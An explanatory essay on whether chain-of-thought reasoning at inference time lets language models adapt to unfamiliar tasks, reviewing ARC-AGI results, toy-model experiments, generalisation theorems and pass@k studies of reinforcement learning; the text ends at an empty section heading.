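# Whether Inference-Time Reasoning Lets a Language Model Adapt to Unfamiliar Tasks Without Further Training

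## What the question means and how reasoning models work

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Researchers disagree about how well such a model can handle tasks unlike those in its training. Some think the written steps let it work out how to do an unfamiliar task, while others think the steps only recombine what it learned in training.

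Two kinds of puzzle from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, illustrate the difference. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the format never varies, and the foundation has published many examples for developers to train on. People take about 30 seconds to solve one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with a handful of permitted actions. The model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the rules are or what counts as winning.

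A model that has practiced enough grid puzzles might solve the first kind of task just by relying on its similarity to those puzzles. In the game, the model has to work out how to win by pressing keys and using what it observes, because the prompt doesn't contain the information it needs.

### Fixed weights, growing input

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

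$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training means adjusting $\theta$, and inference means running the model without changing $\theta$. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model, and then usually train it further for particular purposes. The model's training distribution is the range of tasks and texts used throughout training, along with how often each appears.

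Since $\theta$ stays constant after that, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that deployed models do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense when they generate text. The word "conventional" matters because a model's behaviour can still change, and can improve, during an attempt without any change to its weights. The input to the right of the bar in the formula grows at every step, since it includes whatever the model has written so far and whatever a user or a game has sent back. The model computes the next token from this input, so once it contains the words "the red block did not move", the probabilities of all later tokens can shift.

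In-context learning means that a model uses examples or feedback in its input to change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. The standard demonstration is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI put worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing the weights. Across 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it did not, so larger models benefited more from the examples.

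Researchers still dispute what happens inside the model when it does this. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has from training, and lists rival accounts that liken it to Bayesian inference or to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) offers a more formal result. It shows that a change to the weights of a transformer block, the repeated layer from which most current language models are built, can reproduce the effect of a context on that block. When the researchers removed the context from Google's Gemma 3 and a Falcon model and patched the weights to compensate, the models gave almost exactly the same scores to each possible next token and produced the same text.

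If a context does the same job as a change of weights, then fixed weights don't rule out learning. But a change of weights can make a model better, worse or merely different, so only experiments can show whether the context will help on an unfamiliar task.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how much the growing input can matter. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, the software that passes a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI's own harness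 kept the reasoning and summarised old material. The score, which compares the number of moves with a human baseline, was 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's.

The weights were the same in both runs. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, the public games are easier than the private ones, and the headline figure combines the effects of the two changes. Even so, a gap of that size is hard to explain unless the model's earlier tokens helped it later in the game.

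### Training a model to write its steps

The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. In 2022 this was a prompting trick: add "Let's think step by step" to a question and the answers improved. Developers now train for it, mostly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set the method out compactly. The model receives a prompt $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and writes an output $y$, chain of thought included. An automatic checker returns a reward $r = 1$ if the final answer is correct and $r = 0$ if not. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward:

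$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r\,]\,\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model regarded as a source of outputs. For mathematics the checker compares the answer with a known solution, and for programming it runs the code against tests. In this basic form nobody grades the steps in between. Training strengthens whatever habits of writing tend to come before a right answer, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, reported that these habits came to include going back over earlier steps and trying other approaches, although no one had programmed either.

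Answers in mathematics and code are easy to check automatically, but most other tasks are not, so the value of this training depends heavily on whether the habits it teaches carry over. Nathan Lambert, who researches this kind of training, argued in early 2025 that they would, in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*. He says that a language model's knowledge is all stored in its weights, and that a chain of thought is the natural way to get at it. The chain breaks a problem into pieces small enough to handle one token at a time, spends more computation on the tokens that matter, and leaves intermediate results in the input where later steps can use them. None of that is specific to mathematics. He also makes the more practical argument that if reinforcement learning teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, that skill will help with almost anything.

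Lambert also had some early evidence. OpenAI had trained models to reason about its safety policies and reported that the effect extended to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the top of leaderboards for creative writing and humour, which are not verifiable domains.

Lambert acknowledges that he is assuming chains of thought suit language models, and he expected ample evidence on the matter by the end of 2025. The bigger problem is that his examples show breadth rather than adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. Humour and creative writing are new relative to the reinforcement learning, but the base model has read an enormous amount of both. A reader commenting on the essay made roughly this objection, that a chain of thought may steer a model to the right region of what it knows without ever taking it beyond that knowledge. In *ARC-AGI-3*, written in the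 spring of 2026, the foundation similarly held that reasoning models do well where the base model knows the domain and exact feedback is available, and that their ability to reason therefore seems to depend on what they know. Lambert's argument is much stronger for generalising from mathematics to comedy than for working out a game with no instructions.

### Longer chains and more samples

A reasoning budget is the number of tokens, attempts or dollars that a model may use on a task. The model can use it in two basic ways. In parallel sampling, the model answers the same question several times independently, and a rule picks the final answer, such as the most common one. In sequential scaling, the model answers once, gets feedback, and tries again with the first attempt and the feedback in its input. A single long chain of thought works like sequential scaling, except that any feedback has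 to come from the model itself. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues compared parallel sampling and sequential scaling in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, using nine models from 2024 and early 2025 and eight kinds of task.

Independent sampling and a longer chain of reasoning bear on adaptation very differently, because each independent sample is generated without access to the others. Drawing more samples shows what the model can already reach with some luck. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The model can use its earlier mistakes to improve only in a chain that continues from its own earlier results.

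A longer chain of reasoning does not guarantee a better result, though. On the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three percentage points of each other, although DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Unusually long outputs were sometimes a sign that a model was struggling. Those models are now old, but OpenAI's July 2026 comparison showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5.6 Sol getting its higher score with about a sixth of the output tokens. When a harness deletes a model's conclusions, the model uses much of its token budget to reach them again.

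### Adaptation in five steps

Adaptation, for present purposes, means improving on an unfamiliar task during the attempt by using what the attempt reveals. It helps to break this up. Imagine a player in one of the uninstructed games who has cleared two levels by pushing a blue block onto a marked cell. On the third level the push has no effect. To recover, the player has to do five things:

1. Notice the failure. The block hasn't moved, and the player must register this instead of carrying on as if it had.
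2. Find the cause. There may be an obstacle, or the key may now do something else, or the block may need unlocking first.
3. Produce another strategy, one that differs in the respect that caused the trouble.
4. Carry it out, perhaps over dozens of moves, without slipping.
5. Check whether the result is the expected one, and start again if it isn't.

Words like "notice" describe behaviour here. A model notices a failure if its later output takes the failure into account, whatever happens inside the model.

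It is useful to separate the steps because a failure at any one of them can produce the same bad score. A model that writes "that didn't work" and then makes the same push again has succeeded at the first step and failed at the third. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means keeping or returning to a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong. A model that has a perfect plan but loses count at the ninetieth move has failed only at the fourth step, which doesn't show that it misunderstood the puzzle.

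Experimenters can also do some of the steps for the model, sometimes without pointing this out. In the sequential tests by Balachandran and colleagues, the critic that gave feedback knew the correct answer. It didn't reveal the answer, but it told the model that its attempt was wrong, so the model didn't have to do the first step, detecting the error, itself. Good results in such tests are weak evidence of how well a model works alone.

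The ARC Prize Foundation uses a slightly different breakdown, with four components: exploration, modelling (building a picture of how the environment works), goal-setting, and planning and execution, which includes correcting course. Much of this overlaps with the five steps, but the Foundation also includes what a player must do before anything has gone wrong. The player must explore for information and form a guess about the goal, because without one it cannot notice that it has failed.

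### Telling adaptation from interpolation

The alternative to adaptation is interpolation, which means answering a new case by blending or recombining patterns from similar training cases. The two can look identical from the outside. A model that solves a puzzle may have worked it out, or it may have trained on many similar puzzles. Finding out would require searching the training data, which developers of the leading models mostly keep secret.

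ARC's grid puzzles reach a model as arrays of whole numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its chain of thought, although the foundation's prompt neither named the test nor explained the colour code. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data.

It also described how a developer could go beyond collecting published puzzles by having a model generate new ones of the same type, solve them, discard the solutions that fail an automatic check, and train on the reasoning that led to the rest. After millions of rounds, the model has trained on puzzles similar to every secret test puzzle without memorising any of the test puzzles themselves. The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two tests, by design or by accident. The colour code is good evidence that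 Gemini 3 had learned the format in training, but it doesn't show how much this contributed to the model's score.

One remedy is to train a small model from scratch, so that the experimenter knows exactly what data it has been given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and its design also shows why novelty should be treated as a matter of degree. The tasks are simple operations on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another shifts the positions by one, which gives PPLEA. The tests can then move further and further from the training distribution, from a combination the model has practised, to a new combination of practised operations, to a mixture of practised and unpractised operations, to only unpractised ones.

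Real tasks are rarely entirely familiar or entirely new. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is new by date, but it is a sequel, and much has been written about the original. The ARC Prize Foundation treats two of its own games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a sensible way to check that the games differ from each other, but it can't measure how much they differ from a training set that nobody outside the developer has seen. All the games also deliberately rely on things people take for granted, such as objects that persist, simple geometry, and gravity. A task with nothing familiar in it would be unsolvable for humans too. An out-of-distribution task is one that differs systematically from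 those in the training distribution, and the kind and size of the difference should be considered in each case.

### Four answers

The first answer is that reasoning at inference time lets a model really adapt to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize takes roughly this view in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), which describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming that the model has human-level general intelligence.

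Zhao and colleagues argue that a model writes a chain of thought by recombining patterns from its training data, producing steps that resemble those it trained on. They think this works near the training distribution but becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond it. The steps may read fluently without following from one another.

According to Yue and colleagues, base models could already produce the reasoning paths that appear after training with verifiable rewards, and the training in their study mainly made the successful paths more likely. This suggests that a model facing an unfamiliar task selects among strategies it learned in training. It could try another strategy if the first fails, but it would not invent a new one.

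The last answer is that real adaptation requires changing the model's weights. The best-known proponent of this view is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel sums up Sutton's position as saying that language models cannot learn on the job and that no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) presents a milder version. It observes that in-context learning often struggles with novel tasks and proposes test-time training, which briefly updates the weights using examples of the current task.

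*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two routes directly. It combines five ways of handling past experience in the context, including keeping none, with three treatments of the weights (leaving them frozen or updating them by one of two training methods). Fourteen of the fifteen combinations are ways to adapt, and the other, which keeps no experience and leaves the weights frozen, is the baseline. The scores count only the first round on each task, before the system has adapted to that task, so they measure how well experience from earlier tasks carries over to the next one. Testing recovery within a single attempt, which the five steps describe, requires a different kind of experiment.

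## A small model whose training data are fully known

Zhao and colleagues trained their letter-string models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so AABD becomes NNOQ. The other operation introduced earlier, the shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A problem consists of a string followed by the labels of the operations to apply, in order. Each training example also includes the worked solution. For APPL with ROT13 and then the shift, the solution consists of the intermediate string NCCY, the label of the remaining operation, and the answer CCYN. The prompt never includes definitions of the labels, so the model can learn what they mean only from worked solutions.

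### New combinations of operations

The models got everything right, including the intermediate string, on pairs of operations from the training set. Zhao and colleagues then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, and accuracy fell to 0.01%. Accuracy was 0% when the tested pair contained an operation that was missing from training.

The 0% results are uninformative. The label of an unseen operation is an arbitrary symbol that the prompt doesn't define, so no solver could have got these problems right. The 0.01% result is much more interesting, because the model had practised both operations. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then got the second operation wrong.

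The error shows in a similar case, where a model trained only on ROT13 followed by the shift was given HUSP and told to apply ROT13 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then labelled the second step as the shift instead of ROT13 and answered HFCU. The correct answer is HUSP, since two applications of ROT13 cancel out. Even the 0.01% accuracy was luck, because ROT13 and the shift give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (about 0.006%), such as ANAN.

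The opposite mismatch also occurred in models trained to apply ROT13 and then the shift. When they had to apply the two in reverse order, they got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the intermediate strings. Both orders produce the same final string, so the models could reach the right answer using the order they had learned. A benchmark that graded only answers would have recorded perfect generalisation. With a third operation, reversal, whose order relative to the shift does affect the result, accuracy on the answers also fell to 0%.

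If the training set contains every pair except the shift applied twice, ROT13 always follows when the shift comes first. The rule "after a shift, do ROT13" fits those examples just as well as "do whatever the next label says", and the model's errors are the ones the first rule would produce.

### New lengths and noisy prompts

Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on strings of that length and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Padding every training input to the same length did not help, but cutting the training text into pieces of varying length did, presumably because this exposed the models to lengths other than four.

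The number of operations had a similar effect. Models did well on the chain lengths in their training mixture and failed on the others. In one example, the model had trained only on problems that apply ROT13 twice. Zhao and colleagues gave it AABD with a single ROT13, and the prompt already ended with the marker that introduces an answer, so the whole correct output was NNOQ. The model did the following:

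1. It wrote NOAZ, which corresponds to no step of the problem.
2. It wrote NNOQ, the correct answer.
3. It wrote the label for ROT13, as if one operation remained.
4. It applied ROT13 again and answered AABD, the string it had started from.

The model produced the right answer but then continued to a second step, because every chain in its training had one. It ended up with the original string, which is a fairly obvious sign of an error, but nothing in the training had linked such signs to trying a different approach.

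For the last kind of shift, the experimenters inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Insertions lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the letters or operation labels lowered it more than noise elsewhere. This is the weakest of the tests, since it isn't clear what the right answer should be once a meaningless symbol has replaced a letter.

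Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, quickly repaired the failures on new combinations. The new examples had to make up only about 1.5 in every 10,000, or roughly 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. A more favorable reading is that the model needed so few examples because it already had most of what the new combination required. On unfamiliar strings, fine-tuning worked only if the new examples closely resembled the test strings.

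### From the toy model to large ones

Zhao and colleagues support their general claim with a theorem. Write $R_{\text{test}}$ for the model's average error on the test tasks, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ for its error on the training examples, and $B$ for the largest error possible on one task. Then, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{(a term that shrinks with more training examples)}$$

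where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with no overlap. The formula is an upper limit on the error. It doesn't imply that a model will do badly when $\Delta$ is large. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the limit is at least $B$, and no model can do worse than $B$ anyway. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the theorem is compatible with anything from complete failure to a perfect score. The experiments have to carry the argument.

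Size alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. On the new combination, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step chains, both scored 0% on one-step problems, while on three-step problems LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.26%. Replacing or disturbing 5% of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B.

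However, the fine-tuning was heavy, with 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about three million examples in a single rigid format. The large model's scores after this fine-tuning don't measure how it would do if someone instead explained the operations in words and let it write as much as it liked.

The kind of training is a bigger obstacle to the inference. Every chain that these models learned from was correct and followed a fixed template, so none showed a mistake and a recovery. The models also never received a reward for reaching the right answer by another route. Reasoning models do get such a reward, and their developers report that backtracking emerges from it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing intermediate steps does not by itself produce a general method. Zhao and colleagues' broader claim, that a chain of thought only recombines training patterns, seems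 too strong for a test of one training recipe. They acknowledge that an artificial world of letters may not capture the complexity of language.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a toy model trained with the kind of reward that the letter experiment lacks. The model receives a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, plus a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point on the starting point's chain. It can write down any number of points along the way. Its training includes no worked solutions, and it earns the reward only if it finishes at the correct end.

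The simplest method is to follow the arrows one at a time, but other methods also earn the reward. For instance, a model could wander back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training nevertheless leads to direct arrow-following, provided that a share $c$ of the training problems start within a fixed small number of steps from the end. The training time needed to make each step correct with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ grows no faster than

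$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a constant. The learned method then works from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training.

Without such easy problems, if every training problem starts at a distance proportional to $n$, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. On a long route, an untrained model will almost certainly make a random jump before it reaches an end, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Small changes to the weights therefore barely affect its expected reward, so the reward gives almost no indication of which changes would be improvements.

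The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model has a single layer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Only part of that layer is trained. The model must start slightly more likely to follow an arrow forwards than backwards, which stands in for what a real model learns in pretraining. The proof also requires the training problems to be either easy or hard, with nothing in between, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is an artefact of their method.

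In experiments they dropped most of these simplifications. They trained a one-layer model on chains of 12 points, only on problems that needed at most four steps, and tested it on problems that needed up to 11. It solved all of them by following the arrows. In the experiment with letters, by contrast, a single extra step reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved for a variable in a system of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems at difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that difficulty. After training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. With a mixture from 1 to 10 it still solved 91.6%, although it had never trained on anything as hard as the test. They say that generalisation fails entirely without the easy problems, which seems too strong given the 52.9%,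 but the gap is large. Training on only very simple problems also failed to carry over to the hard ones. These results come from one small model on one kind of problem, and whether such training gives large models new strategies is a separate dispute.

### Composing single steps

Suppose a model has learned each single step fairly well but has never seen the full task. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, asked how quickly errors build up when it strings the steps together. Let the task have $T$ steps, each consisting of $k$ tokens, and let $R_i$ be the model's average loss on step $i$ when everything before it is correct. Their main result is

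$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{B\,k}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $B$ is again the largest possible loss. The idea behind the proof is simple. If the final answer is wrong because the chain went wrong, there was a first wrong step, and up to that point the model was in a familiar situation. The chance of going wrong somewhere is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step. The factor $k/\log 2$ converts losses into mistakes, because a model that picks a wrong token must have given the right one a probability of at most one half.

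Unlike the theorem about letters, this formula can guarantee success on a task that never appeared in training, as long as the task's individual steps did. A further result shows that, with $n$ examples of each step, the error due to limited data grows with $\sqrt{T/n}$ rather than with $T$, because a single predictor learns all the steps from their combined examples.

The theory requires each written state to contain everything needed for the next step, and the training examples for each step to resemble the situations that arise at that point in the full task. If the examples don't resemble those situations, an extra error term appears for every step. The theory covers only supervised training, not reinforcement learning or search at inference.

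Liang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. When the model used a chain of thought, it wrote out the current string and the remaining operations at each step.

| Training data | Chain of thought | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single steps only | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
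| Single steps only | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The chain of thought greatly improves accuracy, but the model in the first row still does worse on long problems than its three-step score predicts. If each step failed independently at the rate implied by that score, the model would solve about 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. This is probably because a state with eight operations left looks quite unlike a single-step training example, which is the situation the extra error term covers. Training on three-step chains removed most of the problem. Leaving the current string and remaining operations out of the written steps brought some of it back, lowering average accuracy at seven steps from 85.4% to 67.6%.

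In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat a chain of thought as a series of easier questions. For example, a model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can find 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. This turns an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, but a slightly wrong answer to one question changes the next.

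How bad this gets depends on two numbers. Let $\phi$ be the most by which the model's answer can change, relative to a small change in the question, and let $\delta$ be the same thing for how the next question depends on earlier questions and answers. In the main case, the error after $K$ steps is at most proportional to

$$1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}$$

The sum stays bounded if $\phi\delta$ is below 1, grows in proportion to the number of steps if it equals 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Zhang and colleagues also show that without a limit on these sensitivities, the error can be as large as the scoring allows, even for a model that is very nearly right on every question. This is consistent with the sum of step losses in the other theory, because that theory only counts whether a chain has gone wrong, while this one measures how far the result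 is from the right answer. Both theories assume away a hard part of unfamiliar tasks, though. Zhang and colleagues take the rule for splitting up the problem as given, but a model facing a new task has to find one.

### When more steps make things worse

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, studied a problem in which the length of the chain can be varied freely. The prompt contains examples of a linear relation, and the model must work out the hidden list of coefficients $w$. Each reasoning step takes the current estimate and improves it using the same examples. After $t$ steps from an initial estimate of zero, the remaining error is

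$$w - \hat{w}_t = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} A S\right)^t w$$

$A$ is the correction rule learned in training, $S$ summarises the examples in the prompt, $\alpha$ is the number of examples per unknown coefficient, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. With one unknown, the bracket is a number that multiplies the error at every step. A value of 0.5 halves the error each time, while a value of −1.2 makes it grow in size by a fifth and change sign each time.

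The correction rule is good enough only if training includes enough different tasks. Below a critical number of tasks, the first few reasoning steps help, but beyond some best length each further step makes the estimate worse, even though the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Above the critical number, the error shrinks exponentially towards zero if the prompt has more examples than unknowns, and levels off if it has fewer. In the limit of unlimited training tasks, a prompt with half as many examples as unknowns leaves half of the initial error however long the model reasons, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to remove it.

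These results are exact only for linear regression with a simplified transformer, and the "thoughts" are lists of numbers. Experiments with a more standard form of attention showed the same broad pattern, with slower improvement. Still, the result shows that a longer chain can do worse than a shorter one.

### What the training covered

The most useful comparison is between two models from the same family. After fine-tuning on three of the four pairs of letter operations, Qwen3-14B solved the fourth pair 0.01% of the time. Liang and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B on reversal only in single-step examples, never in multi-step chains, and it solved 87% of nine-step test problems. For duplication, the operation that transferred worst, the figure was still 67%. In both experiments the models wrote down the intermediate string and the remaining steps, so neither model size nor writing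 down this information explains the difference.

The training data probably explain the difference. Liang and colleagues showed their model each operation on its own as well as chains of one, three and five steps. A rule such as "after a shift, do ROT13" would have failed constantly on that data, and the simplest rule that worked was to apply whatever operation came next. The letter models saw only one length of chain and at most three pairs, so they could get every training example right without learning to apply each operation separately. Ordinary operation names like "reverse" may also have helped Qwen3-4B.

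When the only feedback is a reward, simple cases also matter because a model has to succeed by chance often enough for the reward to favour the right step. On long problems, it may almost never succeed in a way that training can use. Once the arrow-following model had learned the right step on short problems, it could repeat that step on longer ones, so it needed no new step at inference. The letter models that met an unknown operation had no way to find the new step they needed, because their prompts contained neither an explanation nor any feedback.

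## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or selects existing ones

The letter models learned only from correct worked solutions. Reinforcement learning could in principle do more, because it can reward a solution that no training text contained. Yue and colleagues tested whether this happens by comparing trained models with their base models, giving both many attempts at each problem.

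### What a base model can reach with many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time it tries. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.02$ per sample, a single sample nearly always fails, but 256 independent samples include a correct one with probability $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99.4%. If reinforcement learning then raises $p$ to 0.8, users see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though the base model could already produce a correct solution.

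Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Yue and colleagues therefore drew $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counted the number $c$ that were correct. Their estimate for one problem is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so a trained model can score higher than its base model at small $k$ and lower at large $k$. Take two problems, each of which the base model solves 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The trained model's pass@1 is now 40%, compared with 2% for the base model, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%. The base model overtakes it at 35 samples.

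Yue and colleagues found curves of roughly this shape in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six problem sets, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples.

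They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

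After step 150, nearly all the improvement was on problems from the training set. Pass@256 fell throughout.

The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model had failed to solve only one of those.

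Two models can solve the same problems with different reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also examined the text of the solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own more typical solutions. But this comparison used 16 solutions to each of only two problems, which is weak evidence that all the reasoning paths were already in the base model.

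Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of samples, so the measure can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a model given many samples may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses, the largest sample count in the AIME curves, would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the models' reasoning. Among the hardest school word problems that each model had solved at least once, the base model had a valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that looked guessable, the base model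 had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6.

One of the solutions printed as correct is less convincing than it looks, because it reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain things. The base model first gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error and starts again. It then reaches an impossible equation and tries another approach. The model responds to its own failures even though it has had no reinforcement learning. In its last attempt, however, it gives 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, and 805 for a sum that comes to 905.

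Guessing can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests. The objection weakens the evidence from competition mathematics, but the main finding still holds.

The claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve has weaker support. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. On new problems from the competition set, models trained with three of them slightly outperformed the base model at 256 samples. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models outperformed it, although the base model already scored 96.2%. The drop in the table occurred with longer training using one algorithm. It seems safer to conclude that this training barely widened the range of solvable problems than that it generally narrows it.

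The training may have been too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported correct solutions where the base model had found none. This doesn't contradict the results for short training on mathematics, but it is evidence against treating them as a limit of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues don't treat them as a limit either, and suggest more training, better exploration and practice in environments where a model acts over many turns.

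The word "new" is also ambiguous. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited samples a base model would eventually write any solution. If each sample has a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem, 256 samples will almost always miss the solution. Training that raises that chance to one half could count as selecting an existing strategy, but the strategy would have had no practical use before the training.

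### Learning to combine known skills

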